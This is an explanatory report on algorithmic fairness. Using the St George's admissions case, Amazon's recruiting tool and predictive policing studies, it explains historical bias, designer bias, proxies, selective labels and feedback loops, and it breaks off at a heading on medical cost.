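# The limits of algorithmic fairness: historical bias, designer bias and missing social context in deployed systems

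## A 1980s admissions program and the basic terms

Algorithmic fairness is the study of whether automated systems that score, rank or classify people treat them justly, and of what to do when they do not. Employers use such systems to sort job applications, banks to decide on loans, welfare offices to pick claims for investigation, police forces to direct patrols and hospitals to choose patients for extra care. Most are statistical models that find which characteristics went with which outcomes in records of past cases, then apply those patterns to new people. The records often cover periods when some groups unfairly fared worse than others, and the people who build the models decide what to predict and which information to use. Lawyers, philosophers and social scientists work on the problem alongside computer scientists. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science dates the emergence of algorithmic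 fairness as a full academic field to the late 1990s.

One of the best-known cases is older than the field, and simple enough that all its parts are visible.

### St George's Hospital Medical School

In the 1970s Geoffrey Franglen, vice-dean of St George's Hospital Medical School in London, began writing a program to take over the first reading of applications. He was an admissions assessor and found the reading slow. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Untold History of AI*, assessors rejected about three-quarters of applicants on the written form alone, while about 70% of those interviewed got an offer, so most of the selection happened on paper. Franglen also hoped to have every applicant judged by the same rules, regardless of who handled the form.

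The Commission for Racial Equality, the public body that then enforced Britain's race discrimination law, later investigated how Franglen had built the program. According to the Commission's report, quoted in *Protected Grounds and the System of Non-Discrimination Law* (Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2025), Franglen watched the selectors' decisions over several years and adjusted the program to match, taking account of academic performance and everything else the selectors treated as relevant. To match their decisions, he gave negative weights to being female and to being non-Caucasian.

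In 1979 the program and the human assessors graded the same applicants and agreed 90 to 95% of the time. By 1982 the program was doing all the first screening. In *A blot on the profession*, an editorial for the *British Medical Journal*, Lowry and Macpherson (1988) explained that the program inferred race from surname and place of birth because the national application form had no question about it. They reported that as many as 60 of the 2,000 applicants each year may have lost an interview purely because of their sex or race.

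Sixty in 2,000 is 3%, which sounds minor. But only about a quarter of applicants got an interview at all, roughly 500 people. If the number of interviews stayed the same from year to year, up to one in eight of them went to the wrong person. (IEEE Spectrum puts the applicants at 2,500, which would make it about one in ten.)

Some people inside the school knew about the problem. Joe Collier, then a senior lecturer there, recalled in a blog post more than thirty years later that a senior committee had reviewed the program before its adoption and seen nothing wrong. In 1984 a junior administrator, William Evans, raised concerns, and a manager told him to keep them confidential. In November 1986 Collier walked past an open door while Evans was entering applications, and asked him to change the sex and race on one of them. The applicant scored 19 when entered as male and Caucasian, which meant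 an interview, and 37 when entered as female and non-Caucasian, which meant a rejection.

Collier and a colleague, Aggrey Burke, reported the school to the Commission, which found it guilty of discrimination. According to Hansard (1988), the record of the British Parliament, the Commission reported on 25 February 1988 and the school accepted its findings. The school later offered places to three applicants it had turned away.

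Retellings of the case contain two errors. The smaller one is in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving automated systems, which files the editorial of 5 March 1988 under 1998. The other is to describe the program as trained on data. Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018), in *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, calls the old admission files the program's "training data", and the Eticas Foundation writes that the program "was trained" on past screenings. According to the Commission, Franglen studied admission decisions and put in the weights himself, so he knew the penalties were there. Machine learning, the family of methods behind most current systems, derives its weights from the data automatically and can arrive at the same penalty without anyone having chosen it. Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius also draw this contrast.

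### The vocabulary of prediction

A *label* is the recorded outcome that a model is trained to predict or, in Franglen's case, that a program was tuned by hand to reproduce. At St George's, the label was the panel's grading of each past applicant. For some tasks, such as spam filtering, people mostly agree on the labels, so a model has a sound record to learn from. No comparable record exists of who deserved a place at medical school, and Franglen used the panel's opinion instead.

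*Features* are the inputs: exam results, sex, surname, birthplace and so on. Each feature carries a weight, and the weighted features add up to a *score*. IEEE Spectrum reports that a non-European name cost an applicant 15 points and that being a woman cost three on average. The magazine describes these as deductions, whereas on Collier's screen the penalties pushed the number up, but the sizes fit exactly. In simplified form:

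score = (points for everything else) + 15 if the name is non-European + 3 if the applicant is a woman

Collier's applicant had 19 points for everything else, and 19 + 15 + 3 = 37.

A *threshold* is the cut-off that turns a score into a decision. At St George's it lay somewhere between 19 and 37. If the threshold was *t*, anyone scoring *t* or less got an interview, but a man with a non-European name needed *t* − 15 or less on everything else. Adding 15 points to a group's scores is therefore the same as holding that group to a threshold 15 points stricter. Even so heavy a penalty denied interviews to dozens of people rather than hundreds, because it changed the outcome only for applicants who scored more than *t* − 15 but no more than *t* on everything else. Stronger applicants met the stricter threshold anyway, and weaker ones would have missed the ordinary one.

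The 1979 trial could not have revealed any of this. Its agreement rate of 90 to 95% was an average over all applicants, so it did not show whether the decisions, right or wrong, disadvantaged one group more than others. Agreement with the panel was also not evidence of fairness, because the panel's own fairness was in doubt.

Race and sex are *protected attributes*, characteristics on which the law forbids or limits unequal treatment. In Britain at the time, the relevant laws were the Race Relations Act 1976 and the Sex Discrimination Act 1975. A *proxy* is a variable that carries information about a protected attribute. Surname and birthplace were proxies for race here, so race affected the decision even though it was not on the application form.

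Human selectors used the same proxy without a computer. McManus, Richards and colleagues (1995), in *Medical school applicants from ethnic minority groups*, followed 6,901 people who applied to study medicine in 1990 and analysed the British nationals among them. Among applicants with similar qualifications, the odds of acceptance (the number accepted divided by the number rejected) were 1.46 times as high for white applicants as for applicants from ethnic minorities. When the researchers added surname to the analysis, the odds were 1.68 times as high for applicants with European surnames as for those with non-European surnames, and ethnic origin made no measurable further difference. Since a surname reveals nothing about aptitude, they concluded that selectors were using it to identify ethnic origin and to discriminate. The estimate for ethnic origin was imprecise enough to allow a modest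 separate effect, but the finding is hard to reconcile with the idea that minority applicants were simply weaker in some way the exam results missed.

A surname is a proxy that anyone can recognise, but other proxies are less obvious. Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius imagine a company that discovers that 90% of people who drive a particular model of car, live in a particular postcode and were born between 1981 and 1987 have dark skin. A person reading through a list of features would be unlikely to connect that combination with race, but a procedure that searches for correlations could find it easily.

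Proxies also make a system harder to check, because unequal treatment of a group is difficult to measure when the records do not identify its members. Lowry and Macpherson pointed out that the share of minority students at a school means little without knowing their share among applicants, which nobody could look up in 1988. The Commission recommended adding a question on racial origin to the form. The admissions service began collecting the information in autumn 1989, partly because of the St George's inquiry.

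### Bias in the data and bias in the design

Lowry and Macpherson wrote that the program added no bias of its own and was "merely reflecting" what the selection system already contained. There is good evidence for the second claim. St George's had a better record than most London medical schools, with non-European names making up 12% of its students, against 5% at Westminster. McManus and colleagues also compared their results with an earlier national study of people applying in 1986, the year Collier saw the screen, and found that the gap in odds had been 2.7 then, compared with 1.46 in their own study. Selectors across the country were discriminating, mostly when they judged written applications. *Historical bias* is bias of this kind, which a model inherits from data that record a world, or a set of decisions, shaped by past unjust treatment.

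The word "merely" understates the responsibility of the program's author, though. Franglen chose to reproduce the panel's gradings when he could have looked at how admitted students went on to perform. He gave sex a weight and had the program infer each applicant's race from a form that did not ask for it. When an internal review found the rules about names and birthplaces, he replied that they came from data on previous admissions and would have only marginal effects. In that reply, he presented a decision as though it were a fact about the data. The old files showed what selectors had done, but not whether a new system should do the same. *Designer bias* is bias that enters through choices like these about the label, features, categories, threshold and tests.

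Automation copied the existing bias and made it uniform. A prejudiced selector affects only the forms that selector reads, and other selectors may be fairer, but the program applied one fixed set of penalties to every form for four years. The Commission found that many staff did not know what the program contained, and that those who did know failed to report it.

Joseph Weizenbaum, the computer scientist who wrote the early chatbot ELIZA, distinguished these two routes before Franglen's program was finished. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), he described a program as a set of rules that people write for a machine, so it carries its author's assumptions about how to solve a problem. He added that the data carry human judgement too, since somebody has to select them. Weizenbaum also warned against relying on programs one does not understand. He compared this to a tourist looking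 for his hotel room by tossing a coin at every turn, who may well get there without this being evidence that the method works.

Twenty years later, Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum's "Bias in Computer Systems" (1996) offered a fuller scheme with three categories. *Preexisting bias* enters software from social institutions, practices and attitudes. One of the paper's examples is a program that automated the British Nationality Act 1981. The Act treated a woman as the mother of all her children but a man as the father only of his legitimate ones, so a program that applied the Act correctly reproduced that rule. *Technical bias* comes from the constraints of the technology, as when a screen has room for only a few names, which favours those the software lists first. *Emergent bias* appears in use, when the people or circumstances differ from those the system was built for.

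St George's is mainly a case of preexisting bias, with perhaps some emergent bias. Nationally, the share of medical applicants with non-European surnames rose from 11.2% in 1981 to 22.9% in 1986. If the school's own applicants followed a similar trend, a penalty dating from 1979 applied to about twice as large a share of them in 1986 as in 1981, without any change to the code.

Friedman and Nissenbaum's categories do not exactly match the split between historical and designer bias. Their scheme classifies a programmer's personal prejudice as preexisting bias because it comes from society, while this report classifies it as designer bias because it enters through a choice the programmer makes. Sorting bias by where it enters is useful in practice because it shows where somebody could have intervened.

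### Two senses of "bias"

Statisticians use the word "bias" without any moral charge. For them it means systematic error, the gap between what a method yields on average and the true value. If *θ* is the true value and *θ̂* the estimate, then

bias = (average of *θ̂* over many repetitions) − *θ*

A bathroom scale that always reads a kilogram too heavy is biased in this sense, but it isn't unfair to anyone. In ordinary speech, calling a decision biased means calling it unfair.

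The St George's program shows that the two senses can lead to opposite conclusions about the same system. The program reproduced its label, the panel's gradings, fairly accurately, and its penalties made it more accurate because the panel penalised the same people. A statistician checking its output against the old decisions could have reported little systematic error. But the program was systematically wrong about the actual promise of women and minorities as doctors, and the school had no record of that promise to check against. *Label bias* is a gap between the recorded label and what it is meant to measure that differs between groups.

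Friedman and Nissenbaum define a computer system as biased if it discriminates both systematically and unfairly against some people in favour of others. A lender's program that turns down people who consistently fail to pay their bills discriminates systematically, but most people would not call it unfair. An unfair result that occurs once, by accident, does not qualify either, because it is not systematic. A program that marks applicants down for ethnic surnames is biased because it is both systematic and unfair. From here on, "bias" by itself has this moral sense, and "systematic error" refers to the statistical one.

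The definition depends heavily on the word "unfairly", which was easy to apply at St George's. The penalties were explicit and illegal, and Collier could expose them by changing two entries on a screen. Unfairness in current systems is seldom so easy to establish, which raises three questions. How does bias get into a model when nobody types in a penalty? Can fairness be a property of a model at all, when proposed measures of fairness conflict and much of what matters lies in the society around the model? And how much do correction and auditing (structured testing for unequal treatment) achieve once a system is making decisions about real people?

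## Historical bias: how past treatment enters data and predictions

Machine learning can produce penalties like Franglen's without a programmer specifying them, because training searches for the weights that best reproduce the recorded decisions. If the selectors marked women down, a penalty for being a woman makes the predictions match their decisions more closely, so training will tend to produce one.

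### What a record is accurate about

Historical bias can arise even when data describes the world accurately, because past injustice may have shaped that world. In *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning*, Suresh and Guttag (2019) use the term only when a model produces results that people have good reason not to want despite perfect measurement and sampling. In their example, women ran 5% of the Fortune 500, a list of the largest American companies, in 2018. An image search for "CEO" that returned women 5% of the time would have reflected this accurately. Whether it should do so is a question about values that better data would not settle. Google changed its results to show more women.

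Label bias is a fault in the measurement. Write *Y\** for the thing the builders of a model care about and *Y* for what the file contains. A label is biased between groups A and B when

average of (*Y* − *Y\**) in group A ≠ average of (*Y* − *Y\**) in group B

Suresh and Guttag give a medical example of what they call "measurement bias". Doctors more often miss or misdiagnose a condition in women than in men when self-reported pain is one of its symptoms, so diagnosis records undercount women with the condition more than they undercount men. A US health-care algorithm that used patients' past costs as a measure of their medical need had the same kind of fault. Random errors that affect everyone equally do much less damage, because they tend to average out with enough data.

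Even when every label is correct, a sample can be unrepresentative, with too few cases of some kind for a model to do well on them. About 45% of the pictures in ImageNet, a widely used collection of 1.2 million labelled images, came from the United States, compared with 1% from China and 2.1% from India. Models trained on it were worse at recognising bridegrooms in pictures from Pakistan or India than in pictures from North America or Western Europe.

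Historical bias and underrepresentation in the data need different remedies. Suresh and Guttag imagine an engineer whose smile detector misses too many women's smiles. She fixes the problem by collecting more pictures of women. Her colleague has a model that rates job candidates, trained on ratings by human assessors, and it rates women too low. He also collects more data on women, but the model doesn't improve because the new ratings come from the same prejudiced assessors.

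Past admissions are harder to classify because their bias depends on what the label is taken to measure. The file correctly records what the panel decided, but it is an unreliable record of who would have made a good doctor. If a school only wants to forecast its panel's workload, the decisions themselves are the target, so *Y* equals *Y\** and there is no label bias, although the forecast carries forward the panel's prejudice. If the school wants to find good doctors, the same file has label bias, and it also has historical bias because past injustice caused the error.

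A better label, such as how students performed on the wards, could in principle remove the label bias, but not necessarily the other effects of past treatment. If one group had gone to worse schools because the state had restricted where their parents could live, a perfectly accurate measure of performance could still show that group behind.

### Deleting the protected attribute

The obvious precaution is to delete race or sex from the file before training. A small example shows why this fails.

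In a hypothetical example, two equally able groups, A and B, each have 1,000 applicants. In the past, selectors admitted 50% of group A and 30% of group B. In group A, 900 applicants live in the North postcode and 100 in the South, and for group B the numbers are reversed. The selectors considered group but not postcode, so each group's admission rate was the same in both postcodes. Developers now delete group from the data and train a model on postcode alone.

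| Postcode | Group A: admitted / applied | Group B: admitted / applied | Everyone: admitted / applied | Model's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 450 / 900 | 30 / 100 | 480 / 1,000 | 48% |
| South | 50 / 100 | 270 / 900 | 320 / 1,000 | 32% |

With nothing but postcode to go on, the best prediction for any applicant is the past admission rate of that applicant's postcode. The average prediction for each group is then

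group A: 0.9 × 48% + 0.1 × 32% = 46.4%

group B: 0.1 × 48% + 0.9 × 32% = 33.6%

So far the deletion seems to have partly worked. The gap between the groups was 20 percentage points in the old decisions and is 12.8 points in the scores.

But a school has to admit or reject each applicant, so it needs a threshold. Suppose it admits everyone with a score above 40%. Applicants from North all score 48% and get in, while those from South all score 32% and are rejected. The model therefore selects 90% of group A and 10% of group B, an 80-point gap that is four times the gap under the prejudiced selectors.

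The threshold widens the gap because it ignores the size of the difference between the predicted chances. Applicants from North used to have a moderately better chance than those from South, but the threshold admits everyone from North and no one from South. If the school had instead admitted each applicant by lottery, with the predicted 48% or 32% chance, the gap would have stayed at 12.8 points. The threshold admits 1,000 people where the selectors admitted 800, but the gap would have widened even with the original 800 places. If the school drew 800 names at random from those who cleared the threshold, about 720 would come from group A and 80 from group B.

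Deleting the attribute did make some difference, because a model that kept it would have given scores of 50% and 30%, and the same threshold would have admitted all of group A and none of group B. But a proxy doesn't have to be strong to do harm. If postcode matched group in only 60% of cases, the predictions would be 42% and 38%, and the threshold would admit 60% of A and 40% of B, reproducing the original gap of 20 points. A match rate above 60% would widen the gap.

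The example is extreme because postcode is the model's only input. If exam results were added, scores would spread out, and living in South would change the result only for people near the threshold, as the penalties at St George's did. But a real file contains many weak proxies, which together may identify a person's group better than a postcode can. Movva (2021) notes in *Fairness Deconstructed* that COMPAS, a score US courts have used to estimate the risk of reoffending, does not take race as an input, but its inputs make race easy to infer.

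### Amazon's recruiting tool

Amazon ran into the same problem with applicants' sex. *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018), a Reuters story based on five people familiar with the project, reports that the company had been building programs since 2014 to score job applicants from one to five stars. A team in Edinburgh, which grew to about a dozen people, made 500 models for particular jobs and locations, using CVs that Amazon had received over ten years, most of them from men.

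By 2015 Amazon had realised that its models' scores for applicants to software developer and other technical jobs were not gender-neutral. The models penalised CVs containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and marked down graduates of two women's colleges. Engineers edited the programs to ignore those terms, but roughly 50,000 others remained. The models also favoured verbs that were more common on male engineers' CVs, such as "executed" and "captured", which few people would have thought to remove. Amazon disbanded the team by the start of 2017.

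Amazon's recruiting tool is a less clear example of historical bias than it sounds. Amazon said that its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates, though it did not dispute that they had looked at its recommendations. Besides being biased against women, the tool often recommended unqualified people for all kinds of jobs, according to Dastin, with results that were close to random. Amazon would probably have abandoned it even if it had treated women fairly.

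The cause is also less certain than most summaries suggest. A male majority among the CVs does not by itself lead a model to favour men. If 900 men and 100 women apply and the company hires a tenth of each, the word "women's" does not help predict who gets hired. A penalty needs another cause. Perhaps women had done worse than men with similar CVs, and the models reproduced those past decisions. Or perhaps the models rewarded resemblance to the typical CV, so anything unusual in a mostly male sample counted against the applicant. In that case, the fault would be a poor design choice applied to an unrepresentative sample. Dastin's sources described the CVs but not the outcome the models were trained to predict, so their account fits either explanation.

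### Outcomes nobody observed

The school and Amazon also could not tell from their files how the people they turned away would have performed. *Selective labels* are outcomes recorded only for people who were previously selected, searched, hired or released.

*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) works through the standard example, bail. A judge decides whether to set bail and how much, and the defendant either pays or stays in jail. Someone in jail cannot miss a court date or commit a new crime outside, the outcomes that bail risk scores are meant to predict. The data therefore lack these outcomes for people whom judges distrusted and for people who couldn't afford bail.

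Suppose 100 defendants look identical on file. A judge releases 60 of them, and 12 of those (20%) fail to return. The judge held the other 40 partly because of things that aren't in the file, such as how they behaved in court or whether a relative had come to vouch for them. If half of those 40 would have failed to return, the true rate for all 100 is 32%. A model trained on the released defendants would predict 20%, and if a court relied on it and released everyone with this profile, more would fail to return than predicted. The court couldn't have detected the error from the file, because with 40 outcomes missing, the true rate could be anything from 12% to 52%.

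*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) derives only partial answers, similar to the range from 12% to 52%, when a judge may have seen information that the algorithm lacks. Exact answers require two assumptions. Among people with the same recorded characteristics, selection (here, release) must be unrelated to the outcome, and every kind of person must have had some chance of selection. Both are doubtful in court, because judges are supposed to notice things that are not on the form, and there are some defendants whom no judge releases.

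De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argue that the usual statistical corrections often fail even when the data include everything the decision-makers saw. Those corrections typically use cases with known outcomes to estimate the outcomes of similar cases, which is impossible where the experts always decided the same way and left no known outcomes. The paper proposes filling in the missing outcomes from the experts' judgement where they reliably agree. This is sensible if they agree because they are right, but they may also agree because they share a prejudice. Selectors across Britain agreed about non-European surnames, and using their judgement to fill in missing outcomes would have recorded their prejudice as fact.

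Selective labels can bias a model in favor of the group that the original decisions harmed. Movva cites work by Arnold, Dobbie and Yang, who found that released white defendants were more likely to commit pretrial misconduct than released Black defendants, which suggests that judges released white defendants more readily. If judges released only the Black defendants who looked safest, a model trained on released people will tend to underestimate the risk of the Black defendants still in jail.

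A dataset can misrepresent who offends when it records cases nobody checked as cases where nothing happened. In the notation of *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, the recorded label is *Y* = *Z* × *Y\**, where *Y\** is the true outcome and *Z* is 1 if someone observed the case and 0 otherwise. *Y* is therefore 0 both for an innocent person whom officers searched and for a guilty person they did not search. If the dataset omits *Z*, a group that officers search twice as often will appear to offend about twice as often, even when the true rates are equal.

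Selective labels are common. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists research on them in medical testing, hiring, lending, financial auditing, content moderation and wildlife conservation. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) points out that child welfare agencies learn whether a child ends up in foster care only if they first accepted the case for investigation. The paper adds that the problem is worst where the earlier selection was biased.

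### Feedback loops and predictive policing

Police records include only offences that somebody reported or an officer found. They mostly don't show whether a street with no recorded offences had none or was not being watched. Predictive policing software uses these records to forecast where crime will happen or who will be involved. If police also use the forecast to decide where to send officers, it influences which crimes enter the records, and the next forecast is based on those records. This is a *feedback loop*, in which a system's outputs shape the data it is next trained on.

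Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To predict and serve?*, tested this on drug crime in Oakland, California. They chose drugs because a large national health survey measures drug use independently of the police. They combined the 2011 survey with a synthetic population, a simulated set of residents matching the city's demographics, to estimate how many drug users lived in each part of Oakland. The estimated rate of use was fairly even across the city, but in the police data, two areas with largely non-white and low-income populations, around West Oakland and International Boulevard, had about 200 times as many drug arrests as the areas outside them.

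They then ran the Oakland records through an algorithm published by PredPol, one of the largest vendors. The algorithm, adapted from an earthquake model, uses the type, place and time of recent offences to predict the next day's crime in each square of a grid, and flags the squares with the highest predictions for extra patrols. It does not use data on race. Over the simulated year, Black residents would have experienced targeted policing at roughly twice the rate of white residents, and people of other races at 1.5 times the white rate, although estimated drug use was about equal across these groups.

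In the first run, Lum and Isaac assumed that extra patrols would not discover extra crime. In the second, they raised the number of observed crimes by 20% wherever the algorithm had sent officers, and added those crimes to the data for later days. The gap between the predicted crime rate in targeted squares and the rate elsewhere kept widening. Lum and Isaac concluded that such software is "predicting future policing, not future crime".

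Lum replied to several objections to the study in *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, published by the Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG), a non-profit research organisation. One objection was that people do not always take drugs at home, so a map of where users live is a poor map of drug crime. Lum answered that about 65% of the recorded incidents were for possession, and that most drug use happens indoors, in homes or at social gatherings. That makes the map reasonable, though a party or a nightclub may be far from home. Users would have to travel a great deal to turn an even spread into a 200-fold difference between areas.

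A stronger objection is that PredPol did not predict drug crime. Its chief executive, Brian MacDonald, explained in Mic's *(Exclusive) Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows* that police can enforce drug laws selectively in different neighbourhoods. HRDAG replies that the argument applies to any model that uses unadjusted police records. The mechanism does apply to any such model, but the size of its effect depends on the offence. A burglary victim usually has a reason to call the police, whereas drug possession rarely has a victim who would. Lum and Isaac picked the offence whose records are easiest to check, but those records are also likely to be unusually bad. The 20% in the second run was also an assumption, so the simulation shows that a feedback loop can form but not how strong it would be in a real city.

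Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2018), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, explain mathematically why the loop runs away. Picture an urn with balls of two colours, one colour for each of two neighbourhoods, A and B. Each ball stands for a recorded crime. Every day the police department does the following:

1. It draws a ball at random, notes the colour and puts the ball back.
2. It sends its patrol to the neighbourhood of that colour.
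3. The patrol discovers a crime with probability *λ*A if it is in A, or *λ*B if it is in B.
4. If it discovers one, the department adds a ball of that colour to the urn.

Let *p* be A's share of the *N* balls. A gains a ball with probability *p* × *λ*A, and B gains one with probability (1 − *p*) × *λ*B. For a large urn, the average daily change in A's share is therefore about

*p*(1 − *p*)(*λ*A − *λ*B) / *N*

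If the two crime rates are equal, this is zero for any *p*, so nothing pulls the patrols back towards an even split. The share drifts while the urn holds few balls, then settles at a value that depends on the starting balls and on early luck. (The limit is a random draw from a beta distribution whose parameters are the starting numbers of balls.) Suppose earlier policing had left 60 recorded crimes in A and 30 in B, although the neighbourhoods were equally safe. A would go on receiving about two-thirds of the patrols indefinitely, typically give or take five percentage points, and the data the department collected would not reveal the error.

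If A's crime rate is even slightly higher than B's, *p* keeps rising until it reaches 1, so in the long run A gets all the patrols and B gets none. A department that divided its patrols in proportion to crime rates of 11% in A and 10% in B would send 52% of them to A.

However, the urn can take a very long time to approach its limit. Starting from 100 balls of each colour, with A's crime rate double B's, A's share reaches 90% on the average path once the urn holds about 9,000 balls. With rates of 11% and 10%, reaching the same share would take more than three trillion recorded crimes. The limit therefore has no practical importance when the rates differ only slightly, and the more realistic worry is the equal-rates result, in which an old imbalance never corrects itself. Real software may move faster than the urn, because PredPol's algorithm uses a sliding window of recent crimes and flags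 only the top squares, whereas the urn never discards old data and allocates patrols proportionally.

The model also treats crime rates as fixed. If patrols deter crime, officers would find less of it where they go most, which would work against the loop. Residents report crimes regardless of where officers patrol, and Ensign and colleagues find that these reports weaken the runaway effect without removing it. Their remedy is to give a discovered crime less weight the more heavily the department was already patrolling that neighbourhood. In the urn, this means keeping each discovery in A with probability 1 − *p* and each discovery in B with probability *p*. The chance of adding a ball is then *p*(1 − *p*)*λ*A for A and *p*(1 − *p*)*λ*B for B. Both share the factor *p*(1 − *p*), so the balls accumulate in proportion to the true crime rates. The correction works because the department knows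 where it sent its officers, which amounts to having recorded *Z*.

### Records made by breaking the law

Such adjustments cannot correct records of events that never happened. *Dirty Data, Bad Predictions* (Richardson, Schultz and Crawford, 2019) examined thirteen US jurisdictions that had used or developed predictive policing tools while under government investigation or court-supervised reform for corrupt, racially biased or otherwise illegal policing. In nine of them, data from the period of misconduct were available to train or inform the software. The evidence on the other four was inconclusive.

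Police records can include crimes that never occurred and omit or understate ones that did. Officers in New York planted drugs on innocent people to meet arrest quotas, and commanders there went to crime scenes to talk victims out of filing complaints. The Los Angeles police recorded about 14,000 serious assaults as minor offences between 2005 and 2012. They were already working with PredPol when the error came to light in 2015, although there is no evidence that the software used those records. People who distrust the police are also less likely to report crimes. The data can therefore overstate drug crime in a badly treated neighbourhood while understating assault.

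Richardson and colleagues acknowledge that they could often show only that tainted data was available to a system, not that the system used it, because secrecy made it impossible to trace a particular bad record into a particular forecast. Their strongest case is Chicago, where they found that tainted data had gone directly into the city's system. Its "heat list" named around 400 people whom the police considered likely to be involved in violence. As Lum and Isaac recount, one of them was Robert McDaniel, a 22-year-old Black man with no violent record, who in late 2013 got a surprise visit from a police commander warning him not to commit any further crimes. The study by Richardson and colleagues establishes that departments based forecasts on records that investigators had good reason to distrust, and that few departments or vendors did much to check those records, but it does not measure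 how inaccurate the forecasts were.

Many of the early versions of these systems are no longer in use. Chicago stopped using its list in 2019. The Los Angeles police agreed to drop some of their data programs (AI Now Institute, *LAPD to scrap some crime data programs after criticism*) and gave up PredPol in 2020, citing the cost. Santa Cruz, an early customer, banned predictive policing the same year. PredPol renamed itself Geolitica and closed at the end of 2023, but SoundThinking, a larger police technology company, hired its engineers, acquired its patents and still sells software for directing patrols. Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has prohibited systems that rely solely on profiling or personality traits to predict whether a person will offend, but it still allows forecasts about places.

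### When a recorded difference is real

The postcode example stated that the two groups were equally able, but the numbers in the table would be the same without that statement. Admission rates of 50% and 30% could come from a prejudiced panel judging equally able groups or from a fair panel judging groups of which one was better prepared, so the record of decisions alone is not enough to determine which explanation is correct.

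Defenders of predictive models are right that some neighbourhoods have more burglaries than others, and that a police department that ignored this would be failing the people who live there. P. Jeffrey Brantingham, an anthropologist who co-founded PredPol, argued in a 2018 article, quoted by Richardson and colleagues, for working hard to detect and correct biases in police data "rather than rejecting such data out of hand". The Markup (2021), an investigative news site, reported that a study by PredPol's founders in Los Angeles found about the same arrest rates for people of colour whether the software or human analysts had picked the hot spots. This is some evidence that the software made nothing worse, but it does little to show that the forecasts were unbiased, since the analysts may well have been working from the same records and habits.

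Settling the matter requires information from outside the decisions, which is easier to get for some outcomes than for others. One source is data that the suspect institution did not collect. In Oakland, the drug survey provided such data and suggested that enforcement was the main explanation. For burglary or assault, researchers can use surveys that ask people whether they have been victims of crime, although Lum and Isaac note that the US survey gives national estimates and provides little information about individual cities. Homicide records are more trustworthy than most because most bodies are found. The public's calls to the police could be used instead of arrests, but they may also be biased. HunchLab, another vendor, described them as free of enforcement bias, while Richardson and colleagues object that callers have prejudices too. They also cite the US National Academies, which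 in 2018 considered it an open question whether such calls are racially biased.

Another approach is to track how the selected people later perform. If a school has held group B to a higher standard, the members of B who only just got in should outperform the members of A who only just got in. The comparison has to be between borderline cases because averages over all admitted students can differ even when the school applied one standard, since one group may have more outstanding applicants. Research on police searches uses a similar idea. Movva cites a large study of traffic stops by Pierson and colleagues, which found that officers searched Black drivers on less suspicion than white drivers.

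The most informative data come from decisions made deliberately at random. A tax office can audit a few hundred returns drawn by lot, a police force can assign some patrols by lot, and a medical school can interview a few applicants whom its program would have rejected. Each of these provides labels that are missing because of past decisions. Random decisions have drawbacks that rule them out in some fields, since no court will release dangerous defendants to improve a dataset. But courts do sometimes assign cases at random to judges, some of whom are more lenient than others. The outcomes of defendants released by lenient judges then show what would have happened if similar defendants jailed by stricter judges had been released.

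Reweighting gives training examples different weights so that group and label are no longer associated. This moves predictions closer to the truth if the recorded difference between groups comes from biased labels, and further from it if the difference is real. A real difference can still result from past injustice. Suresh and Guttag point out that even a perfect measure of crime might show more of it in poorer neighbourhoods for historical reasons. A model trained on that measure would be accurate, and a city could use the same forecast to decide where to send more officers or where to spend more on schools.

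## Designer bias: choices made by the people who build the system

Deciding what to do with a forecast is one of many choices people make when they build a system. They also decide what problem the system should solve, which label stands for the goal, which features and categories to use, who labels the examples, where to set the threshold and which groups to test. Two competent teams can make any of these choices differently, and the choice often changes who is harmed.

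### The problem and the label

American universities use prediction to decide how to spend their financial aid. Passi and Barocas (2019) recount in *Problem Formulation and Fairness* how a university with $20,000 to spend could pay one needy student's full tuition or split the money into four $5,000 discounts for wealthier applicants who would otherwise go elsewhere. Those four students would each pay the remaining $15,000 a year, bringing in $240,000 over four years. A team that wants this income will predict how big a discount each applicant needs, while one that wants the most diverse class with a given graduation rate will predict who graduates. Both teams' statistics could be flawless, but the first plan would still shift aid from poorer applicants to equally qualified richer ones.

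Designers who have chosen a problem must still choose the label their model will predict. One of the two researchers spent six months of 2017 as a data scientist at a large American e-commerce company. A subsidiary, which they call CarCorp, collected the details of people with poor credit who wanted car loans and sold those details to dealers as "leads". Its managers wanted better leads so that dealers would keep buying. After some argument, the staff agreed that a good lead was one that the dealer receiving it would finance. The obvious label was each dealer's past decisions, but few dealers shared those. The staff then turned to credit scores, because market research suggested that people scoring above 500 were much more likely to get a loan. The task of improving lead quality had become one of predicting whether a person's credit score was above 500.

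The two labels favour different people. A model trained on dealers' decisions sends most borrowers to the dealer most likely to accept them, but it also learns any prejudice in those decisions. A model trained to identify scores above 500 may hide everyone below that score, including people whom some dealers would have financed, but it may also send borrowers to dealers who used to pass over people like them. Passi and Barocas do not choose between the labels, because the choice depends on whether it matters more to give each borrower the best chance of a loan or to counter the dealers' prejudices.

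The models barely outperformed chance for scores near 500, and the company halted the project before any borrower was affected. The fieldwork is useful mainly for showing that the availability and price of data determined the label, and that the staff never explicitly debated the ethics. The researchers studied only one company, although they saw similar dynamics in its other projects.

Managers' decisions not to use a model can also harm people. Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and Matz (2020), in *The Managerial Effects of Algorithmic Fairness Activism*, asked about 500 Americans with management experience whether a company should adopt an algorithm for hiring or lending. Reading an essay that presented bias in AI as inescapable weakened their recommendations to adopt by 0.28 standard deviations. But the cases came from studies in which the algorithm produced smaller gaps between groups than the existing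 process did, so a company that decided against adoption would have kept the more unequal option.

### Medical cost as a measure of medical need

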